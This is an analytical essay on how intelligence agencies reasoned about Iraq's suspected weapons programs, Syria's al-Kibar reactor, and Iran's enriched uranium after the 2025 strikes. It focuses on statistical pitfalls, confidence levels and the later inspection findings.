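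An invented example shows how this produces a false trend. Suppose satellites photograph 10 depots twice each in one month, and each pass has a 30 percent chance of catching a tanker. Analysts will count an average of 6 sightings from the 20 passes. The next month the satellites photograph each depot six times, and the average rises to 18 sightings from 60 passes, although the trucks are behaving as before. In the third month the satellites also cover 20 depots that nobody had photographed regularly, where trucks are just as common, so the count rises again.

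| Coverage | Passes | Sightings | Sightings per pass | Depots with at least one sighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 depots, 2 passes each | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | About 5 |
| 10 depots, 6 passes each | 60 | 18 | 0.3 | About 9 |
| 30 depots, 6 passes each | 180 | 54 | 0.3 | About 26 |

An analyst who sees only the sightings will report that activity has risen ninefold and spread from 5 depots to 26. The last column rises because the chance of at least one sighting at a depot is 51 percent with two passes (1 − 0.7²) and 88 percent with six (1 − 0.7⁶).

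Analysts can correct for this by dividing the number of trucks by the number of passes. If they had counted 30 trucks instead of 18 in the second month's 60 passes, the rate would have risen from 0.3 to 0.5 trucks per pass. With unchanged traffic, the count would usually fall within about 7 of the expected 18, so 30 would suggest that traffic had really increased, but it wouldn't show what the trucks were carrying.

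Dividing sightings by the number of satellite passes doesn't help with a newly photographed depot, because there is no earlier rate for comparison. Satellites had not regularly photographed the depot at Al Musayyib before March 2002, because nobody had associated it with chemical or biological weapons. Analysts nevertheless reported that its truck traffic had expanded. The commission finds only that more photography may explain at least part of the increase. Even so, the analysts had no sound basis for claiming that Iraq had added "much" of its stockpile in the last year.

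The estimate of the stockpile's size had a different basis. Iraq had never fully accounted for the chemicals it possessed before 1991, and analysts estimated what it could have made from the missing ones. They based the upper limit of 500 tonnes partly on the size of Iraq's stocks before the 1991 war. This estimate of what Iraq might possess assumed that the missing chemicals still existed.

### What the UN inspectors found

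UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after nearly four years away and could test some of these claims on the ground. The IAEA examined the tubes and agreed with the Department of Energy that they were probably for rockets.

It also exposed forged papers describing a deal for Iraq to buy 500 tons of uranium from Niger. A foreign service had already sent reports of such a deal when an Italian journalist gave the papers to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. INR soon doubted they were genuine, but the CIA did not examine them critically for months. In January 2003 President Bush, citing the British government, told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. When the IAEA received copies of the papers, it immediately concluded they were fakes. One gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but July 7 was a Friday that year.

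The inspectors also searched the site where Curveball said the mobile laboratories operated. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the search took place three days after Powell's speech and that the samples contained no trace of biological agents. By the time they left in March 2003, UN teams had carried out more than 700 inspections and found no active program for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The inspections could detect at least some violations. The teams established that Iraq's al-Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range, and they supervised the destruction of dozens of them.

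### Why negative results changed so little

American analysts had long been prepared for searches to find nothing. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* quotes the agencies telling Congress in 1999 that they had no direct evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its programs, but that given its past behaviour this "must be regarded as likely". In a later memorandum on the mobile laboratories, the CIA went further, arguing that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

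That argument contains a mistake that is easy to make. A failed search does make it more likely that the laboratories are well hidden if they exist. It also makes it less likely that they exist. In an invented example, officials think there is an 80 percent chance that the laboratories exist, and a search would find them half the time if they did. After one failed search the chance falls to 67 percent:

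0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20) ≈ 0.67

After three independent failures, the estimate falls to 33 percent. If each search would find the laboratories only 5 percent of the time, three failures lower it only to 77 percent. Analysts who thought the inspectors had little chance of finding a truck in a country the size of Iraq could therefore reasonably have lowered their estimate only slightly, but they had no grounds for treating the failures as evidence that the laboratories existed. They also needed to judge the chance of detection separately for each kind of weapon, because an enrichment plant is much harder to move than a truck.

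Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons left. One explained that Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers tended to treat these reports, too, as disinformation. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program, a much higher standard than analysts had applied to Curveball's claims or the tubes.

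The number of suspected sites may have added to the confidence. In *State of Denial* (2006), the journalist Bob Woodward reports that the invasion force received a list of 946 sites that might hold banned weapons or related material. By his account, the general in charge of its intelligence realised that he could not say with confidence that any particular site held such weapons or material.

If the list was that long, it would have been easy to misread. If each of the 946 sites had a 1 percent chance of holding weapons, independently of the others, the chance that at least one held them would be more than 99.9 percent. But the sites were not independent, because if Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991, nearly all of them would be empty for the same reason. Adding another hundred doubtful sites would then provide almost no evidence about whether a program existed.

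### The lesson of 1991 and Saddam's bluff

Analysts had reason to fear another hidden program. Their predecessors had missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites before the 1991 war, and had judged in November 1990 that Iraq probably wouldn't have a weapon until the late 1990s. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq admitted in the mid-1990s to more than 30,000. The National Intelligence Council later observed that analysts in 2002 were worried about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

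The earlier mistake was a good reason to distrust reassuring evidence from Iraq, but a much weaker reason to accept alarming evidence from Curveball. Years of bombing, inspections and sanctions had also changed Iraq's situation since 1991, and many of its nuclear scientists had left for better prospects abroad.

Saddam made it very hard to tell whether Iraq still had banned weapons. In the summer of 1991, after inspections proved more intrusive than he had expected, he secretly ordered the destruction of undeclared weapons. Iraq did not document the destruction properly, so it could not prove it later. Saddam had to show that he was disarmed to get UN sanctions lifted, but he also wanted Iran to think he was still dangerous. Iraqi officials kept obstructing inspectors even when there was nothing incriminating to find, partly because a thorough inspection would have revealed Iraq's weakness.

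Probably only six or seven senior officials knew of Saddam Hussein's decision to halt Iraq's programs for weapons of mass destruction. When he told his generals in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised, and some still didn't believe him. So even a spy on the general staff might have sincerely reported that Iraq had chemical weapons.

American analysts could not easily have discovered that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, but they could have considered the possibility. In 12 years they did not produce a single paper on whether sanctions, or the fear of getting caught, had led him to do so. A senior intelligence officer for the region told the commission that the idea was so far from what analysts believed that it would have been hard to publish even as an exercise in arguing the other side.

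### Overconfidence and political pressure

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that the agencies' conclusion was plausible but that they held it too confidently. He thinks better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. The commission largely agrees. It calls the belief that Iraq retained some chemical weapons capability in many ways "the only sensible conclusion", but criticises the further claim that Iraq was producing weapons again.

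Others blame pressure from an administration that wanted a war. The commission found no evidence that pressure had changed the estimates, and every analyst it asked denied altering a judgment. Those denials are weak evidence, since people may not notice the pressure or may not want to admit to it. The commission also said it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used" the assessments, as quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

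The dates are better evidence for Jervis. Analysts raised their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons program in 2000 because of Curveball's reports, before Bush took office. The CIA concluded that the aluminum tubes were for centrifuges in 2001, before Congress was debating a war. Foreign services that had no part in writing the American estimate also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had shared reports and sometimes relied on the same sources without knowing it.

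But politics had some effect in 2002. The Department of Energy rejected the main evidence for a nuclear program and still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding one, partly because of uranium reports that other agencies gave little weight. Its representative denied any pressure, but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. Analysts also said that the approaching war had led them toward worst-case assumptions, since American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. Assuming the worst may be a sensible way to prepare an army, but readers of the estimate needed to know that analysts were doing it.

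Jervis's account seems right about the basic belief, which predated the push for war, but it explains the confidence less well. A more careful estimate might have stated that Iraq probably kept some old chemical weapons, that nobody could show it was making new ones, and that the evidence of a nuclear program was weak. INR came close to this on the nuclear question with the same information.

### The reforms that followed

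Some changes dealt with sources. The DIA began reissuing the reports of known fabricators with a warning or recall notice. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its sources. Until then, analysts often could not tell whether five similar reports came from five people or one. Officers who handle human sources began to join the drafting of national estimates at the start, so that they could object if an estimate relied on someone they distrusted. But in 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which sources had gone into a finished paper, so withdrawing a bad report did not reveal every judgment that depended on it.

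Other changes dealt with analysis. A 2004 law required the agencies to set up ways of testing alternative explanations. The commission wanted permanent groups of critics "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that these groups would not be enough unless ordinary analysts also tested alternatives as each piece of evidence came in. ODNI's later standards on sources, assumptions and confidence address the same weaknesses.

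These rules might not have prevented all three errors. The rules on sources would probably have removed the exile group's defector from the estimate and exposed how much of it depended on Curveball. The case of the tubes is less encouraging, because the agencies already had a good alternative explanation from the Department of Energy and most of them rejected it. They needed someone to look up the dimensions of a rocket. For the trucks, they needed a count of satellite passes, which the people who scheduled the satellites could have supplied.

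Some evidence suggests that the agencies became more willing to correct themselves. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) lists a series of CIA retrospectives, one of them titled "Iraq: No Large-Scale Chemical Warfare Efforts Since Early 1990s". In their 2007 estimate on Iran, the agencies dropped their 2005 judgment that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. Showing that they also became more accurate would require scoring many estimates against what later proved true. The National Intelligence University found that the agencies still lacked common criteria for their confidence levels in 2019.

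## Identifying a concealed building: Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007

On 24 April 2008, US officials showed reporters photographs taken inside a building that Israel had bombed in eastern Syria the previous September. They had high confidence that the building, near al-Kibar on the Euphrates, was a nuclear reactor, but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program. After their failure over Iraq, US intelligence agencies wanted to make clear how much of each conclusion rested on evidence and how much on reasoning. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), also explains how they identified the building despite Syria's extensive efforts to disguise it.

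### From contacts to a building

The agencies learned who was involved several years before they learned where the work was.

| Date | What was happening | What US agencies knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 1997 | North Korean–Syrian nuclear contacts probably begin | They had some reports but did not yet understand them |
| 2001 | Construction probably starts | North Korean nuclear organizations are working with senior Syrians |
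| 2003 | Construction continues | The work is probably nuclear; location unknown |
| 2005 | Construction continues | There is a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region |
| 2005–2006 | The building looks finished from outside | Satellite images show a large building of unknown purpose |
| Spring 2007 | Syria lays cooling pipes to the river | Photographs of the interior show a reactor |
| Early August 2007 | Syria finishes the pipeline and pump house | The reactor could start at any time |
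| 6 September 2007 | Israel destroys the building | |

Israel reportedly found the reactor after its failure to detect Libya's secret nuclear purchases led it to review all its intelligence on proliferation in the region, according to Bowen, Dover and Goodman in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*. *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a profile of the site by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonproliferation group, dates the start of the Israeli military's own intelligence effort to 2004.

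American accounts differ slightly on who recognised the reactor first. KPBS (2008) reported that, according to officials, they did not know about the facility until Israel gave them its initial intelligence. CIA director Michael Hayden, in a speech quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), said that a foreign partner had first identified the building as a reactor, but that his analysts had already marked it as suspicious on satellite images. Both accounts can be true if the Americans had seen the building without recognising it as a reactor. Hayden added that the cooling pipes would soon have shown that it was a reactor anyway. That is plausible, but a CIA director has reason to want it to be true, and the pipes appeared only a few months before the reactor was ready to run.

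### What Syria could and couldn't hide

Al-Kibar was a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, the general type that Iraq first asked France for in the 1970s. Graphite slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so the reactor can run on natural uranium, and plutonium builds up in the fuel itself. Syria therefore needed neither an enrichment plant nor the separate uranium targets that Iraq would have had to move in and out of Osirak.

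US officials thought the reactor was about the same size as North Korea's at Yongbyon, which produces about 25 megawatts of heat. As a rule of thumb, such a reactor makes one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt. Running 300 days a year, al-Kibar would have made about 7.5 kilograms, close to the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold. According to NTI, it could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

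From above, the bare reactor hall would have had an outline much like Yongbyon's. After finishing the hall, Syria added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which turned it into a plain box. The site lay in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor. The building lacked the large electrical supply, heavy ventilation and visible cooling system that analysts would expect at a reactor.

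The walls and roof hid the reactor, but it still needed cooling. Carbon dioxide would have carried heat from the core to heat exchangers, which would have passed it to water. Removing 25 megawatts would take about 600 litres of water a second if the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius. That much water had to come from the Euphrates, so Syria ran pipes up the canyon to an underground tank and a separate pipeline back to the river. Satellites could see this construction, which was hard to explain as part of a warehouse.

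Water pipes also have ordinary uses, so analysts checked for several of those uses. The site had neither the fuel tanks nor the turbines that an oil-fired power station would need, and analysts saw no pipes leading from it for irrigation or water treatment. Hayden described a method of listing the evidence against each explanation, and said that a reactor was the hardest explanation to refute. That was a better test than the CIA had applied to Iraq's aluminum tubes, when it declined even to look up the specifications of the Italian rocket.

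### Matching the photographs

The decisive evidence was dozens of ground-level photographs, taken over a period of time, that reached the Americans in spring 2007. Some showed the building before Syria added the outer walls. Others showed a steel liner for the reactor vessel, covered in small cooling pipes, and the top of the vessel, where the openings for control rods and fuel were arranged much like those at Yongbyon.

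Officials would not say who had taken the photographs, and KPBS presumed it was an Israeli spy. Analysts therefore had to consider whether someone had combined genuine pictures of a Syrian building with pictures of the inside of a different reactor. They found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched satellite images. They could also follow the pictures from a crawlspace near the reactor to a wall, a window and then a ventilation duct visible in satellite images. This is much stronger than the photographic support for Curveball's story about Iraq, where the photographs confirmed only a building's position.

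Syria's demolition of the site accidentally provided a further check on the identification. After the strike, workers covered the exposed reactor vessel with tarpaulins, worked at night and cut holes in the building, probably to remove heavy equipment. On 10 October they blew up what remained. The explosion destroyed the lighter structure but left the heavily reinforced concrete parts, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers. Their positions matched a computer model that analysts had built from the photographs. The public did not see the photographs until the following April, so outsiders had to trust officials that they predated the demolition.

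By the end of October 2007 Syria had buried the site, and it later put up a new building on top. US officials called this behaviour inconsistent with peaceful intentions. The burial and rebuilding are better evidence than Syria's secrecy, since Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years with nothing left to find. But Syria would also have had reasons to clear away an ordinary secret military site that Israel had just bombed. The cover-up fits a hidden reactor well, but it is much weaker evidence of what Syria meant to do with the plutonium.

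### Why identification took six years

Construction probably began in 2001, but the agencies did not know what the building was until spring 2007. For the first four years, reports of meetings and purchases showed that North Korean nuclear officials were working with Syria, but not what they were building or where.

By the time analysts searched the right region, the building was already disguised. They went back through old satellite images, but the only good ones showed the building already complete on the outside. A clear image from the earlier years of construction might have shown the resemblance to Yongbyon, or at least raised the question, but nobody had a reason to photograph that stretch of desert regularly at the time. The builders added the cooling system, the most revealing outside feature, last.

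Analysts' expectations may also have played a part. Crail notes in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that the CIA's unclassified reports to Congress from 2001 to 2006 never named North Korea as a possible nuclear supplier to Syria. In a 2004 report, the CIA instead raised concerns about the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had supplied Libya. The omission of North Korea is weak evidence of what analysts believed, since they could have kept a sensitive suspicion out of a public report. But it fits the officials' description of their early information as a "cloud" of evidence without much precision.

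### High, medium and low confidence

The officials said they had given President Bush four judgments. They rated each one separately:

| Judgment | Confidence at the time of the strike | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a reactor | High | Interior photographs matched to satellite images |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | High | About a decade of visits, meetings and purchases |
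| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, later higher | Similar design, a cargo shipment in 2006, North Koreans in the region |
| The reactor was meant to supply a weapons program | Low | No other plausible use |

The officials' confidence was medium because they had stronger evidence that the two countries cooperated in general than that North Koreans worked at this site. One photograph showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant in Syria with the head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission, but no published picture showed a North Korean at the reactor. The officials became more confident after the strike, when North Korean advisers probably helped Syria assess the damage.

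The officials also stressed that only North Korea had built this type of reactor in the past 35 years. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs Arms Control Wonk, gave the resemblance less weight because Yongbyon was largely a copy of earlier designs. A reporter at the briefing similarly noted that the design of Calder Hall, an early British reactor, had long been available. Lewis accepted that North Koreans were involved but wondered how much Syria could have done without them. The visits and purchases partly answer this objection, but they do not show how much of the design or construction was North Korean.

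The rating was low because of what the agencies had not found. To get a bomb from al-Kibar, Syria needed a plant to make uranium fuel, a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium, and a weapon design. Yongbyon has a reprocessing plant next to its reactor, but the officials said there was none in the al-Kibar region. They had nothing to share about where Syria would get its uranium. When a reporter asked whether Syria was building a reprocessing plant, one official agreed that the reactor made no sense without one.

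### Whether "low" was too cautious

*Cloak and stagger*, an opinion article published in the Los Angeles Times the following month, called the low rating a "bizarre conclusion". The agencies had shown that Syria had secretly built a reactor modelled on one that made plutonium for North Korean bombs, but then seemed reluctant to say what it was for. The article argued that they had overreacted to their mistakes about Iraq and made Syria look less dangerous than their own evidence implied. It urged them to draw obvious inferences and state them plainly.

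The article unfairly accuses the agencies of virtually refusing to draw conclusions. The officials had told the president that the reactor was for a weapons program, and they repeated this to reporters. They said that "low" described how much evidence they had and didn't make them any less sure. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Someone can consistently hold that view and rate the direct evidence for a weapons program as thin.

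The officials had reached the judgment by elimination. The building had no power lines or switching equipment, so it was not meant to generate electricity. They considered it poorly suited to research, and concluded that Syria would hardly have taken on the cost and political risk for anything except weapons. They also considered whether North Korea had built the reactor for itself, to replace Yongbyon, but judged this unlikely. The judgment depended on each of these eliminations, and Crail points out that the officials were much less specific about research than about electricity, saying only that Syria already had better-suited facilities.

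Eliminating other explanations also leaves open whether Syria had decided to build a bomb. Bowen and colleagues describe a "latent intention", in which a state gathers the infrastructure and knowledge for a weapon without taking the political decision to make one. A reactor would also suit a state with that intention. The officials could have avoided much of the confusion by dividing their fourth judgment in two. The first could have stated with high confidence that the reactor would produce plutonium, since they were certain of it. The second could have covered the program that would turn the plutonium into weapons, which they knew far less about.

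"Low" was still an awkward word for the second part. The previous year's estimate on Iran had used "moderate" for plausible but insufficiently corroborated information, and that definition fit the case for a weapons purpose at least as well. Critics therefore had reason to complain about the label, but the agencies were right to signal that evidence was missing. Without the missing plants, nobody could estimate when Syria might have a bomb either, even though the reactor itself was probably weeks or months from starting.

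### Washington and Jerusalem

The American and Israeli governments had shared intelligence and discussed how to respond. A senior administration official told reporters that Washington had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to make Syria dismantle or permanently disable the reactor before it began operating. Israel thought that a Syrian nuclear capability would threaten its existence and that "a different approach was required". The official said that Israel neither asked for nor received American approval. A senior intelligence official added that the United States had not shared targeting information.

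This is the American account of Israel's reasons, and the officials had an interest in keeping some distance from the strike. But it suggests that the two governments disagreed more about risk than about what the building was. Israel was not willing to let the reactor start while diplomats tested whether Syria would give it up. The fact that no reprocessing plant had been found would have reassured Israel only if it trusted itself to find one in time. For Washington, the lack of a known plant left time for other methods. Neither official said that the low rating had determined the American choice.

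Both governments also treated the reactor's start-up as a deadline, as Begin had at Osirak, although Syria would still have needed time afterwards to produce and separate plutonium.

A third option was to tell the IAEA. Syria was obliged to give the agency design information well before construction began, so the undeclared building was already a breach, unlike Iran's undeclared site at Natanz in 2002. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, criticised the decision to withhold the intelligence from him and said the strike had undermined verification. An inspection before the strike could have confirmed the reactor with little doubt, because Syria could not have moved it. But a request for access would have warned Syria, which could have refused and hurried to load the fuel. Its conduct after the strike suggests it would have refused.

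The US government kept quiet about the strike for nearly eight months. The senior administration official said that public confirmation might have pushed Syria to retaliate and started a wider war. The silence may have helped prevent that, but it left outsiders to judge the strike from leaks while Syria removed the evidence.

### Skeptics and the first inspections

Early doubts about the reactor claim were reasonable. The IAEA examined satellite images in October 2007 without reaching a conclusion. Joseph Cirincione, an American nonproliferation expert, and ElBaradei were both skeptical of the claim, according to NTI. The Institute for Science and International Security, which had studied images of Natanz five years earlier, cautiously supported it. After the April briefing, Syria pointed to Washington's earlier claims about Iraq, and President Bashar al-Assad called the building "a military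 site under construction".

Syria allowed one inspection, on 23 June 2008. By then it had bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the ruins, but the inspectors' samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the uranium had come from Israeli munitions, but the IAEA considered this unlikely given the particles' characteristics. The particles could not by themselves identify a reactor, especially one that had never held fuel. They were useful because inspectors, rather than Israel or the United States, had collected them, and because they were consistent with the photographs.

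In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. It cited the building's dimensions, the layout of the site, the capacity to pump water, the uranium particles and the problems with Syria's explanation. In June its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred it to the UN Security Council. Syria gave no further answers, and the investigation stalled for more than a decade.

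### What inspectors found after Assad

In 2024 inspectors took samples at three other places they suspected were linked to the reactor. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples from one place contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into oxide, a step in making fuel. Assad fell late in 2024. *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025) reports that the new government gave inspectors unrestricted access in June 2025.

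The larger discovery came when Syria told the IAEA about a new site in a letter dated 17 July 2026 (Davenport, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, 2026). When Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, visited in August, his team had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach hidden boxes of uranium (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were in fuel rods (The Straits Times, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*), close to the 50 tonnes that outside analysts had long suspected Syria of holding. The team also saw a large store of graphite (Axios, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*, 2026). In 2009 Syria had told the agency that its graphite purchases were for civilian use.

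Excavation at al-Kibar itself uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The IAEA's report of 1 September listed a reactor under construction and a plant that had made its fuel, both of which Syria should have declared. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) notes that the report still called the bombed building "very likely" a reactor. Together, the fuel, the graphite and the cooling system leave little room for another explanation.

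The discoveries also provide some of the evidence the agencies lacked in 2008. They show that Syria had a fuel plant. Syria had little reason to keep making fuel rods after losing the reactor, so it had probably made many of them by September 2007. That supports the American estimate that the reactor was close to starting.

The evidence on reprocessing is more ambiguous. *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, an Associated Press story in the Hindustan Times, reports that the IAEA connected one of the three related locations with "planned reprocessing activities". If Syria had planned a reprocessing plant, the agencies were probably right about the reactor's purpose. But if the plant was still only a plan, they could hardly have found it in 2007, and Syria was much further from a bomb than from a working reactor.

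Grossi said in September 2026 that the reactor was "almost completed" and very efficient at making material for weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). He had gone further the year before, when he said that some of Syria's activities were, in the agency's judgment, "probably related to nuclear weapons" (Newsday). The two statements are compatible if the first is about what Assad had decided and the second is about what the facilities were for. American officials had struggled to explain much the same distinction in 2008.

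On 9 September the IAEA's board declared that Syria was no longer in breach. Inspectors have reported no sign that Syria began a second reactor, so the strike seems to have ended Syria's route to plutonium, whereas Iraq expanded its program after Osirak. But the fuel remained in Syria for 19 years, through a civil war. Israeli officials told Axios that over the last two years Israel had been watching one store of the reactor's material, known as Site 99. Ynet notes that the IAEA did not say in its report whether Site 99 is the place Syria declared. Natural uranium is of little use for a bomb without a reactor, and the agency now monitors the 73 tonnes with cameras.

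## Finding out what a strike left behind: Iran, 2025–2026

Before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had declared its working enrichment plants, and IAEA inspectors visited the sites almost every day. Analysts therefore did not have to work out what the main buildings were, as they had done at al-Kibar. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. Within two weeks, officials had published estimates of the setback that ranged from a few months to "many years". Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and in early December 2026 they still could not verify where its most dangerous uranium was.

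### What outsiders knew before the attack

Iran had three working enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. The Pentagon had studied Fordow for about 15 years. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 26 June 2025 that an officer of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency first saw images of the construction in 2009. He and a colleague then studied the geology, the excavated rock, the ventilation shafts and the electrical equipment. By Caine's account, they realised that the United States had no bomb that could destroy the plant, and they helped develop one, the 30,000-pound Massive Ordnance Penetrator. Iran capped the shafts with concrete shortly before the attack, but the planners knew the dimensions of the caps and assigned the first bombs to break them. The planners could use this work to decide where to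 aim, but not to find out where Iran would be keeping its uranium on the day of the attack.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel attacked, though inspectors never weighed exactly that amount. Its previous quarterly report gave 408.6 kilograms for 17 May, and the agency calculated the rest from later checks and the plants' usual output.

According to the Jerusalem Post, the IAEA counts about 42 kilograms of this material as enough for one bomb, if Iran enriches it further. That amount contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity, so the whole stock would be enough for about ten weapons. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, estimates eight or nine weapons, or 20 to 22 if Iran could use all its capabilities. Further enrichment always leaves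 some uranium-235 behind, which may explain the lower estimate. The higher one presumably assumes less material per bomb.

Iran's stock needed very little further enrichment to reach 90 percent. *Still Missing*, a post on the blog fissionstack, cites a calculation by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, that producing the stock took about 55,330 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) and that bringing all of it to 90 percent would take only another 564. The post adds that 175 of Iran's advanced IR-6 centrifuges could finish the enrichment in about 25 days. That can't be right for the whole stock, because each machine would have to do about 47 units a year, and outside experts usually credit an IR-6 with around five. At that rate, the centrifuges would need about eight months to enrich the whole stock, and roughly three weeks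 to enrich enough for one bomb.

Iran might be able to build nuclear weapons without enriching the uranium further. Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, argues that the debate about centrifuges overlooked this possibility. Iran would first have to convert the uranium to metal from uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, thinks that these crude weapons would be too large for a ballistic missile but would fit in a truck or shipping container.

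As in earlier cases, knowing Iran's capability did not settle what it intended. According to PISM, US intelligence believed that Iran had decided not to resume work on a weapon and was content to deter its enemies by staying close to one. Israel considered that capability a growing threat to its existence. Both views can be correct, since the first is about Iran's intentions and the second is about the danger its capability posed.

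### Competing estimates of the damage

American aircraft dropped 12 of the penetrator bombs on Fordow, and US forces fired 30 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan, according to FDD (2025). David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, judged from commercial satellite images that the Americans had aimed at the ventilation system and the centrifuge hall (OPB, *Satellites show damage to Iran’s nuclear program*, 2025). The images showed where bombs had entered the mountain, but everyone had to infer the damage below. One basis for inference was that centrifuge rotors spin so fast that shock or a sudden loss of power can wreck them even if no bomb reaches the hall.

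The first American estimate leaked on 24 June. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had written it about a day after the US strikes and rated it low confidence. According to PISM, the agency concluded that Iran would need three to four months to restore its capabilities. President Trump, who had declared the sites "totally obliterated", rejected the estimate.

The next day CIA director John Ratcliffe said that new intelligence, from a source or method with a good record, showed that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission assessed that the attacks had delayed an Iranian weapon by many years, and that the delay could last indefinitely if Iran did not regain access to nuclear material. On 2 July a Pentagon spokesman put the setback at one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, described the damage as severe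 but not total, and said that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

| Estimate | What it measured | Result | Published basis | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, leaked 24 June | Time to restore capabilities | 3–4 months | Early intelligence | Low |
| CIA, 25 June | Time to rebuild key facilities | Years | Undisclosed source or method | None given |
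| CIA, as reported by PISM | Time to a first warhead | 12–24 months | Uranium stock and centrifuge damage | None given |
| Israel, 25 June | Delay to a weapon | Many years | None | None given |
| Pentagon, 2 July | Delay to the program | 1–2 years | Internal assessments | None given |
| IAEA, late June | Time until some centrifuges run again | Months | Knowledge of the plants; satellite images | None given |

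Much of the disagreement comes from the second column. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran would have needed 6 months to build a crude weapon before the strikes and needs 18 months afterwards, a setback of 12 months. An official reporting how long Iran now needs will say 18 months, and one reporting how soon the first centrifuges will spin again may say 4. All three figures describe the same damage. The CIA's 12 to 24 months, as PISM reports it, is a time to a warhead, so the setback must be shorter than that. It is also the same range as the Pentagon's one to two years, so it is not safe to treat the two estimates as independent.

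The DIA's estimate was the only one with a public confidence level. Officials disclosed that the level was low and gave this as a reason to disregard the estimate. But low confidence was no reason to think the true delay was longer than estimated rather than shorter. Ratcliffe's evidence may have been much better, but outsiders cannot judge because he did not describe the source or give a confidence level.

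Nobody has been able to test these estimates since. Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The DIA could still be right, because it had estimated what Iran could do, and PISM reads the satellite images as a sign that Iran was in no hurry. The estimates also depended on whether Iran still had its enriched uranium, as Israel had openly acknowledged in its own. Iran needs one small enrichment plant to make a bomb if it has ten weapons' worth of 60 percent uranium, but without that stock it has to start again from low-enriched or natural uranium.

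### Why the Isfahan tunnels survived

Before the war, Iran had stored at least part of this uranium in tunnels under a mountain at Isfahan. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*, Caine reportedly told Congress that the storage area was too deep even for the penetrator bomb, so American forces struck the tunnel entrances. The association suggests that planners may also have worried that blowing up enough of the material could cause a fission reaction, though it calls this unlikely.

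James Acton, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told New Statesman (2025) that blocking the entrances might keep Iran from the uranium for a while but would not destroy canisters deep underground. In Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Uranium Containers* (2026), the blogger Cheryl Rofer, who used to work with nuclear materials, describes overpacks, the large outer containers that protect smaller ones in transport. She writes that if the uranium is in the sturdiest kind, nobody could blow it up in any simple way.

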